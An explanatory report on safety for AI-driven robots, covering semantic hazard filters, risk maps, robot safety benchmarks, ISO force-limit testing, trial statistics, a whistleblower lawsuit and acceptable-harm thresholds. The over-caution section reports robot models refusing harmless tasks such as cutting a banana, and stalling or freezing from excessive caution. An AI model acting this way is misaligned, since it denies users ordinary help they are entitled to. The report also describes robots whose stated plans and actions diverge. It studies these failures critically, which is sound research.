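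For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are that holding the cup above the laptop is unsafe, the arm should be cautious near the laptop, and the gripper should not rotate freely. The software extends the laptop's shape upwards past the top of the robot's workspace and treats this column as forbidden. If a person steers the cup towards the column, the filter changes the command just enough to keep the cup outside it. When the gripper holds a dry sponge, the software removes the column and the arm may pass over the laptop.

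Brunke and colleagues tested this with people steering a real arm. With the cup of water in a scene containing a laptop and books, the arm violated a constraint in 59.4% of time steps without a filter and 41.9% with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, it violated none. They recorded 40 trajectories with the semantic filter across three scenes, and none contained a violation.

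The zero shows that the filter enforced the constraints it received, but not that they were the right ones. In a separate test with more than 50 known constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it produced were correct. At those rates, it would produce about ten correct constraints and six or seven unnecessary ones for a scene that needs ten. Brunke and colleagues also adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so it could do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen.

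The method was also tested only in scenes where nothing moved except the object in the gripper. The filter weighed a penalty for tilting the cup against other aims instead of forbidding the tilt, so the arm could still spill water while staying clear of the laptop.

### Maps of risk

A forbidden column takes no account of a shelf that would catch the water. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, replace it with a map that gives every point in the workspace a risk value. For each pair of held object and nearby object, a language model supplies a weight between 0 and 1 for each of six directions, and a distance over which the risk fades. The risk at a point is:

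risk = φ(A × w) × exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here w is the weight for that direction and σ sets how quickly the risk fades. d is the length of the shortest route through free space from the point to the nearby object. A is the straight-line distance divided by d, so it equals 1 when nothing is in the way. The function φ magnifies weights close to 1, up to about a million.

In one test, the cup was 23 centimetres from the laptop and the weight was 0.99999. With nothing between them, the risk value was about 308,000. A table above the laptop lengthened the route between them to 39.5 centimetres and reduced the value to 0.9. The planner would therefore almost always avoid the first position but have little reason to avoid the second.

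Most of that drop comes from φ. With a weight of 0.5, the same table would reduce the risk only about 17-fold. For weights near 1, the formula overstates how much small obstacles reduce the risk. An obstacle that lengthens the route by 5% removes more than 99.9% of the penalty, although water could still splash past it onto the laptop.

Lee and colleagues then planned movements for a simulated arm and scored them against risk maps that people had drawn up. The planner did not have these maps. A score near 1 means a movement is very risky.

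| Task | Mean risk when avoiding only collisions | Mean risk with the risk map | Change in path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass past fragile objects | 0.654 | 0.014 | 0.96 m to 1.86 m |
| Cup of water near a laptop | 0.580 | 0.408 | 0.68 m to 0.91 m |
| Banana near a hot stove | 0.275 | 0.014 | 1.45 m to 1.75 m |

With the map, the arm went around the laptop instead of over it. The improvement looks small because the human-made map also marks a broad area around the laptop as risky. This method only penalizes risk, so a planner can still choose a riskier path if it is shorter. The filter from Brunke and colleagues instead treats its forbidden column as a hard limit.

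The simulator supplied every object's position and the researchers assigned the names by hand, so these tests did not cover mistakes in perception. They also used stored weights, but a robot that meets an unfamiliar pair of objects has to query a language model, which took a median of 2.1 seconds in a separate test. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second covers about half a metre in that time, so the robot should wait for the answer before it moves.

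### Predicting what will happen next

A robot sometimes has to react to a danger before it appears. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot walking towards a ceiling light that has come partly loose. The floor is clear, so a filter that checks only the current scene lets the robot continue. Once the light falls, the robot may not have time to brake.

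The software gives a vision-language model recent video and measurements of the light's motion. In one trial, the model classified the light as loose and predicted that it would fall within the next eight seconds. The software then calculated where the light would be for up to 17 times at which the fall could start, and enlarged the danger area to allow for errors seen in 1,000 calibration runs. A filter then checked whether the robot could still stop outside that area.

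The robot began to brake after 2.88 seconds and was almost still by 4 seconds. The light came off at 5.8 seconds, and the robot later walked around it. With prediction switched off, the robot continued under the light, which hit it at 6.3 seconds.

Kim, Fradi and colleagues ran 150 simulated episodes per method, with falling lights, collapsing stacks and toppling dominoes. The full system avoided collisions in 99.3% of them, compared with 43.3% for a filter that had the same braking manoeuvre but used only the current positions of objects. Leaving out the calibrated margin changed the number of collision-free episodes by only one.

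Those percentages count stopping as safe, even if the robot does not reach its goal, so a robot that never walked would probably score very well. The designers also chose in advance which objects the software would watch. They assumed that the robot's own movements would not affect those objects, so the method does not yet cover a robot that knocks over a stack of boxes.

If no valid forecast remains, the software switches to an emergency response rather than treating the missing forecast as a sign that nothing will fall.

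### What the benchmarks measure

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series is the best-known set of tests for semantic safety. The first version, from Sermanet and colleagues, has 2,273 test instructions based on edited photographs, hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas. In one injury scenario, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the model has to judge an instruction to slice without the guard. Answers from two 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, matched people's on about 90% of the injury questions. Gemini reached 94.7% when given a constitution of six rules.

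*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which covers rare injuries better and adds generated videos and questions about physical constraints. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues say ASIMOV-2.0 aims to test common-sense facts, for example that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child.

The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared on 30 July 2026. It tests a model that directs a robot by calling a separate vision-language-action model to make the movements. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether the directing model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. This is closer to how a robot works than a question-and-answer test is. The announcement gives no scores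 and refers readers to a technical report.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both movement and judgement, using 75 simulated tasks in five groups, each with three levels. Four groups test movement, and a run succeeds only if the robot finishes the task without breaking a safety rule. In the fifth group, a model is given a still image and an instruction, and must refuse if the instruction is dangerous. Its level 0 contains openly malicious instructions, level 1 physical hazards the model must predict, and level 2 subtler traps.

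The table gives success rates for π0.5, the best of the eight vision-language-action models overall, and refusal rates for the two models that took the fifth group of tests.

| Test | Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping a safe part of an object | π0.5 | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Working with a person | π0.5 | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Avoiding clutter on a table | π0.5 | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
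| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | π0.5 | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| Refusing dangerous instructions | RynnBrain-CoP | 56% | 72% | 36% |
| Refusing dangerous instructions | RoboBrain2.0-7B | 80% | 40% | 20% |

RoboBrain refused most openly malicious instructions but only a fifth of the subtly harmful ones, which a well-meaning person is more likely to give by accident. Both models tested are small research models, so their scores are a poor guide to what the largest current models would do.

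### Recognising a hazard and avoiding it

*LIBERO-Safety* tested one set of models on judging instructions and another on moving the arm. High scores on both kinds of test would not show whether a single robot can recognise a danger and then act on it.

Sinha and colleagues call the gap between a robot's reasoning and its actions "reasoning-action misalignment". A robot may produce a plan that mentions a laptop on the table and then carry water over it anyway. It may also avoid the laptop for the wrong reason, for instance because its training data never showed an arm crossing that part of the table. If someone then moved the laptop, the robot might carry the water over it.

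The robot also has to recognise the danger in time. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's model for directing robots can identify when an event happens in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That may be accurate enough for deciding when to start the next step of a task, but an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 24 centimetres in that time.

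Evidence of how a robot acts is therefore worth more than a correct answer to a question. The best evidence here comes from the filter by Brunke and colleagues, because the researchers measured the movement of a real arm. But its experiments, like those with the risk map, concerned objects near other objects. Neither set tested a case like the blueberry, where the danger depends on the person.

### Nobody can list every rule

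Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to enumerate all semantic constraints, and a rough count supports their view. Brunke and colleagues use 12 spatial relations. With 50 objects that the robot might hold and 50 that might be nearby, there are 30,000 combinations to judge. Ten types of people would raise the number to 300,000, and accounting for the time of day or whether a cup is full would raise it further.

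Rules about the properties of objects make the list much shorter. "Keep liquids away from the space above electronics" covers every cup and every laptop. But broad rules have exceptions, such as a waterproof radio or a phone that someone wants to rinse. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect and that a model needs common sense to interpret one.

Another solution is for a language model to work out the constraints when the robot encounters a new scene, as Brunke and colleagues do. This removes the need for a complete list, but the robot then uses rules that nobody has reviewed. Lee and colleagues instead store their weights in a database, and tested models on 135 pairs of objects, a list short enough for a person to check in an afternoon.

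A reviewed list is better for a robot with a limited set of jobs. The robot can still query a language model about an unfamiliar object, provided it holds still until the answer arrives and treats the object as hazardous if the answer is unclear. A robot meant to do any job in any home will encounter unfamiliar objects so often that it has to rely mostly on unreviewed answers.

### Invented and missed hazards

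Errors can start when the robot detects objects, before it reasons about danger. Lee and colleagues compared programs that outline objects in an image. Across six scenes, the slowest found 29 of 31 objects with no false detections, while the fastest found all 31 but had false detections in every scene. If the robot misses the laptop, no constraint will protect the laptop, however good the language model is.

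Language models did fairly well when they had the correct labels. Lee and colleagues asked three models to classify 30 pairs of objects as risky or safe, and the models matched people's ratings on 27, 28 and 29 pairs. All three made the same mistake on one pair when the held object and the nearby object swapped roles, so a majority vote among them would not have corrected it.

Other errors arise because the image does not show the important fact. Sermanet and colleagues mention a robot that is told to deliver a cake when the package is a bomb. A more ordinary example is an opaque mug, which could be empty or full of hot tea. A robot cannot infer such facts by reasoning better, so the specification should state what to assume. Treating every opaque mug as full adds a few seconds to each trip and avoids the worst mistakes.

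Kim, Park and colleagues also count "hallucinated affordances", which are uses that the robot wrongly assigns to an object, as semantic failures. For example, a robot might try to rest a heavy pan on a glass shelf because it has classified the shelf as a worktop. A list of dangerous pairs would not catch this unless it paired pans with glass shelves.

### How over-caution brings back blanket avoidance

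A model can avoid missing hazards by flagging too many actions as dangerous. In a live test by Sermanet and colleagues, the constitution checker blocked someone from cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing, though the researchers accept that some people would agree.

Unnecessary constraints also reduce the space a robot can move through. Suppose a language model wrongly marks the space above eight objects on a one-square-metre bench as forbidden, and each forbidden column is 30 centimetres square. If the columns do not overlap, they block 72% of the bench. An arm carrying water may then have no path through, like the robots that froze in crowds.

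In the hardest *LIBERO-Safety* tests with a hand in the way, the learned model π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10%, so almost 39% failed without a collision. Cui and colleagues found that models often stopped out of excessive caution, moved back and forth or reached for the wrong object. A conventional planner with complete information about the scene succeeded in 87% of runs without a collision, so most of the tasks were possible.

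Some benchmarks reward indiscriminate refusal. The refusal rate in *LIBERO-Safety* counts only dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Hansen and Xu report that Google's newest model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes only when the area is clear. That is useful in a warehouse, but a robot that followed this no-contact rule could not help anyone dress.

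Caution does not always slow the work down. In a study by Brunke and colleagues, people steering a robot arm to transport bottles completed 132 transports an hour with the semantic filter and 120 without it. With a filter, people can keep working instead of starting again after a refusal. A specification should therefore call for a detour or a lower speed rather than a refusal where either is enough. It should also limit how often the robot may refuse harmless tasks, such as carrying the cup over the sink.

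### Whether physical and semantic safety need separate methods

Sinha and colleagues see no clear boundary between physical and semantic safety. A semantic mistake has physical consequences, and choosing a force limit requires the robot to detect whether it is touching a hand or a throat. They leave open whether one set of methods can handle both kinds of safety.

The filters in this section are evidence for a single method, which is to convert a hazard into a forbidden region. Once the software has converted "water above a laptop" into a forbidden column, it can enforce the column as it would a wall's boundary. The system that predicts falling lights does the same with a danger area that changes over time.

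The blueberry hazard is harder to prevent by limiting the arm's path. An engineer could forbid the robot from reaching near a toddler's hands while it holds an uncut blueberry. But the robot could obey that rule and still leave a bowl of blueberries on a low table, where the child could reach them ten minutes later. Preventing this requires deciding whether to put the bowl there in the first place.

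The strength of the evidence also differs between parts of the system. Kim, Park and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and evidence from experiments. A filter can guarantee that the arm stays out of a given column if its model of the arm is accurate. The forecast of a falling object has statistical support only if new scenes resemble those used for calibration. The choice to forbid the column relies on a language model that did well in a few dozen test cases. A single safety figure for the whole system would hide the weakest evidence.

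Most current designs keep semantic reasoning and physical safety methods in separate layers. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Google's robots use semantic reasoning in the top layer and physical safety subsystems, such as collision avoidance, below it. Lee and colleagues make collision avoidance a hard requirement and treat semantic risk as a penalty to minimize.

For a robot that touches people, a layered design is the safer choice for now. The semantic model can determine whether the robot acts at all, close off parts of the workspace, or lower a speed or force limit, but it should have no way to raise a limit. If the model misclassifies a person's forearm as a cushion, the robot may press in the wrong place, but the force limit for a forearm still applies.

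## Testing whether a robot keeps to its limits

Calculated forces are too unreliable to show that an installed robot keeps to its force limit for a worker's forearm, so an inspector has to measure the force on the real installation. The inspector puts an instrument where the arm would be, lets the robot run into it and compares the readings with the limits.

*Robotics* (ISO, 2023), better known as ISO/PAS 5672, describes how to test whether a robot keeps to its limits. It supports the test annex in Part 2 of ISO 10218, which draws on an earlier report from the US robotics trade association, RIA (2018).

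### A spring and a pad in place of a hand

The measuring device has a spring that represents the stiffness of the body part, a rubber pad that represents the softer tissue on top, and a force sensor. A pressure-sensitive film shows where the load concentrates. DGUV lists a spring for each body region, from 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen to 75 for the hand and 150 for the forehead. The abdomen's pad is very soft and 21 millimetres thick.

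If the robot cannot reach anyone's head or neck, DGUV lets the inspector use the 75-newton spring for every other region, because swapping springs changed the measured force only slightly in practice. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues measured a larger effect. A Franka arm moving at 0.40 metres per second produced 289 newtons on a device set up to represent a hand and 191 on one set up to represent a back. The shortcut is still conservative, because a stiffer spring gives a higher reading.

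Two approved devices can also give different readings for the same impact. To calibrate a device, a machine presses it at 1 millimetre per second up to the force limit and records how far it compresses as the force rises. Under the final draft of ISO's specification, a device is acceptable if the steep part of this curve has at least 75% of the reference stiffness. In the spring model, a device at the soft end of that tolerance would read about 13% low. It could show 245 newtons, within the 280-newton limit for a brief impact, when an exact copy of the hand would show 283, above the limit. DGUV lists a project by its research institute to compare instruments so that inspectors' evaluations become more uniform.

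ISO also wants the device settings to come from the same data as the limits, so new limits will need new devices. According to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, work on a successor to ISO/TS 15066 with revised thresholds began in June 2025.

### Choosing where and how to hit the device

The risk assessment identifies the contacts to test. DGUV tells integrators to consider a worker who reaches in by reflex, leans over to watch, clears a fault or tries to catch a falling part. ISO's final draft then sorts each contact by whether the body part can recoil and how the force develops.

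| Type | Can the hand recoil? | Force over time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Yes | Rises slowly, then stays level | The gripper shoves a hand along |
| Pinch | No | Rises slowly, then stays level | The gripper presses a hand onto the bench |
| Impact | Yes | Peaks and falls to zero | The gripper knocks a hand in mid-air |
| Crush | No | Peaks, then stays level | The gripper drops fast onto a hand on the bench |

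A hand counts as free to recoil only if the nearest fixed object is at least 500 millimetres away. When it is free, inspectors can usually skip the push, because the person can easily move out of the way.

Suppose a gripper could come down on a worker's hand at the bench. The inspector fixes the device to the bench, puts the film against the sharpest surface involved and runs the program at full speed. The force peaks at 240 newtons and settles at 120, both within DGUV's limits of 280 and 140. But the robot fails because the film shows a lasting pressure of 230 newtons per square centimetre under one corner of the gripper, above the limit of 190 for the back of the hand. DGUV advises lowering the force and speed settings first and, if the pressure is still too high, changing the design, for example by adding padding.

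For an impact in free air, ISO offers a choice between a measuring unit that can move and a fixed device whose reading the inspector converts. DGUV always fixes the device, because the results are easier to reproduce, and does not mention a conversion. Under the two-mass model, the conversion for the Panda and a free hand would multiply the reading by about 0.31, so 400 newtons on a fixed device would become about 125. The robot would fail under DGUV's method but pass after conversion. For the chest, the factor is about 0.94, so the choice of method makes little difference.

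### How much depends on the assessor

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues compared five ways to read ISO/TS 15066 for the case ISO now calls a crush, when the robot hits a trapped hand and quickly backs away. For the Franka arm, the most permissive reading allowed 1.29 metres per second. The strictest reading applies the sustained limit of 140 newtons to the measured force. If force rises in proportion to speed, their measurements imply that this reading would allow about 0.19 metres per second. Two assessors could therefore approve speeds that differ by a factor of almost seven for the same robot and hazard.

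No assessors took part in the study, so it shows how much people could disagree about the text but not how often they do. ISO's four contact types should remove some of the confusion because they separate recoil from duration, as Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues recommended.

The choice of test point also affects the measured force. The table gives the peak force on the stand-in for a hand at two points, the second 10 to 20 centimetres farther from the robot's base than the first. The limit for this force is 280 newtons.

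| Robot | Speed | Force at the nearer point | Force at the farther point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

Three of the four robots would have failed at the nearer point and passed at the farther one. An inspector who tested only where the arm was easiest to reach could approve a robot that exceeds the limit 20 centimetres from the test point.

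The study also concludes that ISO's formula mostly overestimates forces on the back, but its own figures do not support this. With ISO's values for the back, the formula allows the Franka arm to move at about 1.02 metres per second. The researchers tested it at 0.63, roughly the speed the formula gives with the stiffness of a hand. At that speed, the spring model predicts about 277 newtons on a fixed device, and they measured 300 and 237. The apparent overestimate seems to come from testing at too low a speed.

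Finding a permitted speed for one point and one body part took about 0.87 hours. Doing this for each of two body parts at three points would take 5.2 hours, and the integrator has to repeat the work whenever the cell changes.

### A robot without a fixed program

Measuring a few contacts works for a conventional cell because the arm repeats the same path at the same speeds. DGUV asks for new measurements after a change of program or parts, a repair or a crash. It also asks for yearly inspections, because worn joints and brakes can alter the forces.

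When a robot is run by a vision-language-action model, moving a cup can change its movements as much as reprogramming it would. The robot might approach the bench from the left in the test and from above the next day, with its arm in a pose that doubles its effective mass. Passing a test at three points therefore shows little about any movements other than those three.

One of DGUV's rules offers a way to test such a robot anyway. The inspector may rely on a force or speed limit only if it is a safety function, built to a required level of reliability. Any other limits must be off during the measurement, or the inspector must assume the worst force, speed and range the robot can produce. A learned policy is not a safety function, so the inspector would ignore its usual gentle behaviour and test the hardest blow that the safety functions still permit, in the pose where the arm's effective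 mass is greatest. If the robot passes, the result holds for whatever movement the policy produces, at least for blunt contact with the surfaces tested.

Relying on a worst-case test makes the robot slower, because it must obey the limit for the worst point throughout the workspace. Such a test also cannot show whether the robot will pick up a knife or wipe a face instead of a forearm. To find that out, testers have to watch the robot choose its own actions.

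### Checking what the robot predicts

Pagliarani and colleagues ask for declared conditions of use, and these determine what the trials must cover. For example, a claim that a robot stays within its limits when wiping the forearms of seated adults in a lit room needs trials with different adults, sleeves, armrests and lamps. Trials with toddlers are needed only if the claim is extended to them.

The next step is to compare the safety margins the robot predicted with the actual ones. Suppose the wiping robot has a limit of 15 newtons and predicts a margin of at least 0.2 for a stroke, which means a force of at most 12 newtons. If the force reaches 13 newtons, the stroke is still within the limit, but the prediction was wrong.

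At a level of 5%, a sound forecast should be wrong in about 10 of 200 trials. Chance alone would produce 16 or more misses in about 4% of such test series, so 16 misses would be a good reason to distrust the forecast. But an acceptable total can hide a condition in which the forecast often fails. If a towel covered the wrist in 20 of the trials and 8 of the 10 misses were in those trials, the forecast was wrong 40% of the time with a towel and about 1% of the time without one. Test reports should therefore give the results for each condition separately.

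Pagliarani and colleagues also call for trials with sensor noise, blocked views and situations outside the training data. A tester might blur the camera image, delay it by a tenth of a second or slide the armrest sideways during a stroke. The robot should lower its estimate of the margin and, if necessary, switch to its fallback. They also want to know whether the robot drops the extra caution once the view is clear, since a robot that stays too cautious after every disturbance is safe but useless. These tests are proposals, without results from a robot that has passed them.

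Demonstration videos cannot substitute for testing, because a polished demo shows a robot only under ideal conditions (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*).

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a developer wants to claim that the wiping robot exceeds its force limit in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual standard of 95% confidence requires enough sessions to make a clean record unlikely for a robot that is worse than claimed:

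(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

The same arithmetic applies whether a failure means too much force or, under a no-contact rule, any contact at all.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

If the robot does 20 sessions a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 sessions still means it uses excessive force about once every 50 days. To support a rate of one failure a year, the developer would need about 21,900 sessions without a failure. At three minutes each, those sessions would take about 46 days of continuous wiping.

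Most published robot experiments are far smaller. The semantic filter by Brunke and colleagues had no violations in 40 trajectories, which at 95% confidence rules out only failure rates above about 7%. In tests by Thumm and colleagues, all 100 impacts stayed within their limits, which rules out rates above about 3% at the same confidence. Both results are encouraging, but a care home would need evidence of a much lower failure rate.

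The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Two hundred sessions with the same volunteer on the same armrest are much weaker evidence than 200 with different people. Deliberately hard trials are good for finding faults, but their failure rate is not the rate in daily use, so a developer needs both hard and realistic trials. If the developer retrains the model, the old trials apply only to the previous version of the robot.

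Trials cannot practically demonstrate the reliability that engineers expect of safety functions. DGUV asks for performance level d, which in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this would take about 3 million hours of trials without a failure, or 342 years for one robot. Engineers instead infer reliability from the design, including its duplicate channels and the known failure rates of its components. Nobody can yet do the same for a large neural network, which is another reason to let safety functions enforce the force limit and use trials for the rest.

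### Injuries at work

Injury records could show whether robots that pass these tests still hurt people, but the records are limited. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders, Şener and Chen found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe-injury reports that US employers send to the federal workplace safety agency. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which caused 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet.

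That is about ten reported accidents a year, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many people worked near robots and for how long. Employers have to file these reports only for amputations, the loss of an eye and injuries that put someone in hospital. A bruise from a force-limited arm would not appear, so the data cannot show whether ISO's limits for pain and minor injury are set at the right level. The data do support the attention test methods give to trapped hands.

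### The lawsuit over Figure's humanoid

A dispute at Figure, a US company that builds humanoid robots, concerns what a manufacturer should do with worrying test results. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued it in a California federal court on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also claims that it dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

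*Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) quotes an engineer's allegation that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". His complaint bases this claim on tests of the Figure 02 model, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* (Landymore) reports another allegation, that a robot left a gash in a stainless steel door.

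Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and calls his claims falsehoods. It had not filed a response in court when the first reports appeared, and the allegations were still untested in early December 2025.

Even if the alleged force is accurate, its meaning depends on how Figure measured it, including the robot's speed, which part of it hit the measuring device, how stiff the device was and whether the device could recoil. ISO's limit for the forehead is 130 newtons, while breaking an adult skull usually takes thousands, so a robot can far exceed ISO's limit and still be unable to fracture a skull.

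What limited the robot during the test also matters. Many factory arms could break a skull, and their safety functions or fences are there to prevent it. If only ordinary control software keeps Figure's humanoid from hitting hard, its full force would count under DGUV's rule for industrial robots. There may be no such rule for a robot sold to households. ISO excludes consumer robots from its test specification, although it says the methods can be used for them where appropriate.

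## Who decides which contact and how much harm to allow

An inspector can measure how hard a robot presses on someone's palm, and researchers can find out what share of people feel pain at that pressure, but somebody still has to decide what share is acceptable. ISO set its limit for the palm at the pressure where three-quarters of the Mainz volunteers had felt pain. A committee that wanted to spare more people could have used the same data to set the limit where only a tenth had.

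Injury limits involve a similar choice. Kirschner and colleagues describe their energy thresholds for sharp objects as 5th percentiles and acknowledge that these do not fully rule out injury. Anyone who adopts such a threshold has to judge that the remaining risk is small enough, and that judgment depends on how bad the injury is, who suffers it and what they get in return.

How much harm is acceptable also depends on how many robots are in use. Suppose a household robot touches its user 20 times a day, and each contact has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a small cut. The user gets a cut about once every 16 months. If 100,000 of these robots are in use, they cause about 200 cuts a day. A user could reasonably accept the risk from one robot while a health ministry worried about the total.

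### No pain, no injury or rare injury

The strictest common proposal is that a robot should never cause pain. The person it touches can tell at once whether it has broken this rule, and for most healthy people pain starts well before injury. But sensitivity varies so much that a limit low enough to hurt nobody would rule out a lot of useful contact. Some helpful contact also hurts, such as stretching a stiff shoulder after an operation. Kirschner and colleagues list "zero pain tolerance" among the conservative assumptions that make risk assessment inflexible, and ISO's pressure limits allow some pain.

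A rule against injury would allow the stretching. Kirschner and colleagues use this rule for sharp objects, in line with current standards, and count even a paper cut as unacceptable. An inspector can check for cuts by looking at the skin. However, the rule treats a scratch the same as a cut that reaches a tendon, so it gives an engineer no reason to prefer a robot that occasionally scratches people to one that occasionally injures them severely. The rule would also allow a robot to cause pain all day if it left no mark, so it needs to be combined with a limit on pain.

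The most permissive proposal is to allow rare injuries that heal. Kirschner and colleagues do not recommend this, but write that their assumption may change "if the robotics community begins to tolerate reversible injuries" such as superficial cuts at low likelihood. People already accept small injuries from kitchen knives, pets and sport. A robot that must avoid any risk of scratching someone could not help a person clear up broken glass.

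"Reversible" injuries include broken bones. A 30-year-old usually recovers from a broken hip, but the same fracture may end an 85-year-old's ability to live alone. A rule that tolerates rare injuries should therefore allow only superficial ones and take account of who might be injured.

Another difficulty is that the people cut would not be the roboticists. Companies that build robots benefit from looser limits because their machines can work faster. The people who would live with the robots also need a say, for example through trade unions and patients' organisations on standards committees. There is also too little evidence to put the proposal into practice, because the pig-foot tests did not establish the energy below which cuts become rare.

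The three proposals suit different contacts, so a specification can use all of them. Routine contact should not hurt. A user could accept a small risk of a superficial cut in exchange for help with a task that involves sharp objects. Worse harm is justifiable only when it prevents a greater harm to the same person.

### When a stricter limit does more harm

Suppose a 70 kg person starts to topple forward from a lean of 3 degrees. A care robot standing beside them tries to swing its padded forearm in front of their chest. In a simple model, the person stays stiff and pivots at the ankles. The force needed to hold them still is:

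F = m × g × sin θ × h ÷ a

Here m is the person's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the person's angle from upright. The height of the person's centre of mass is h, taken as 1 metre, and the height at which the arm pushes is a, taken as 1.3 metres. The force is about 92 newtons at 10 degrees and 181 newtons at 20 degrees.

Stopping someone who is already falling takes more force than holding them still at the same angle, so a weaker arm has to start earlier. The table shows the latest moment an arm pushing with constant force could start and still stop the fall.

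| Highest force on the chest | Latest lean when the arm makes contact | Time since the fall began |
|---|---|---|
| 50 N | 3.5° | 0.2 s |
| 140 N | 8° | 0.5 s |
| 280 N | 16° | 0.75 s |

The first row is the maximum force a Class I robot can exert, and the second is ISO's limit for sustained force on the chest. The last row is the limit for a brief impact, so it does not apply to a catch as long as this one.

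Speed limits also affect whether a robot can catch a falling person. If the forearm has to travel 30 centimetres and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second arrives after 1.3 seconds, when the person is already on the floor. At 0.75 metres per second, it arrives after 0.5 seconds, just in time for a 140-newton catch.

A robot that catches a falling person might bruise their chest, while the fall might break their hip. Suppose that out of 100 falls, a robot with a strict harm limit catches 30 people and bruises nobody, while a robot with a looser limit catches 70 and bruises 35 of them. If one in 20 uncaught falls breaks a bone, the strict limit leads to 3.5 fractures and the looser one to 1.5. These numbers are invented, but a committee setting the limit has to estimate the real ones and decide whether avoiding two fractures is worth 35 bruises. Most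 people would probably say yes, although someone who takes blood thinners might not.

A robot allowed to push hard to stop a fall will sometimes do so when nobody is falling. If a person bends down 20 times a day and the robot mistakes 1% of these movements for falls, it will shove the person about once every five days and could knock them over. The higher limit should therefore apply only after the robot detects a fall. This is an exception to the principle that a robot's perception should never loosen a limit, so the fall detector would need to be as reliable as a safety function must be. A robot that already has a hand on the person's back avoids part of the problem, because it doesn't need to move fast to reach them.

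Manufacturers have a reason to prefer the strict limit even where it leads to more harm, because a bruise left by a robot's forearm is clearly the robot's doing, while a fall it failed to prevent looks like bad luck. Accident records for care robots should include both the injuries robots cause and the falls they fail to prevent.

### Permission to touch

A robot might hold someone's wrist with 20 newtons of force to steady them on a step, because its gripper closed on them by mistake, or to stop them leaving a room. The force sensor gives the same reading each time, but stopping them from leaving could be an assault by whoever made the robot do it. In many countries, touching people against their will can be unlawful even if it leaves no mark.

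A specification that permits a robot to touch someone needs to state the purpose of the contact, the part of the body, who agreed to it, how long the agreement lasts and how the person can end it, as well as a force limit. For example, a user might agree each morning to have their arms and back washed. The robot would ask again before washing anywhere else, and would let go safely if the user said "stop", pressed a button or pulled away.

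For most care, having the robot ask permission once per task is a reasonable compromise. Asking before every touch would be tiresome, and people would soon say yes without listening. If the robot asked only once, when it was delivered, the user would be agreeing to contacts they had never imagined. A person who is falling has no time to answer, so the robot needs permission in advance to catch them.

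Adults might also want to agree to more force than the usual limit allows, for instance in a firm massage. A specification could let them choose how much pain to accept, because they can feel the pain and stop the contact. It should not let them waive the injury limit, because they can't feel in advance how much pressure will damage their tissue.

A person's agreement to contact means little if they misunderstand the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot's approachable appearance can shape people's expectations before they have seen what it can do. For example, someone might agree to be lifted because the robot looks gentle, without knowing how often it drops people.

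Pressure can also make agreement worthless. A worker may accept a robot that causes pain to keep a job, and a care-home resident may accept one because they would otherwise go without a bath. Workplace limits should therefore protect everyone, including people who would agree to waive them, and a care home should offer a human carer to residents who refuse the robot.

### People who cannot agree

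Bystanders usually haven't agreed to any contact with a robot or any risk from it. A courier in the hallway, for example, bears some of the risk from a household robot but gets none of the help. The robot should keep its distance from such people and stay within the strictest pain limit if it does touch them. Pagliarani and colleagues include bystanders as well as direct users in their definition of a trustworthy robot.

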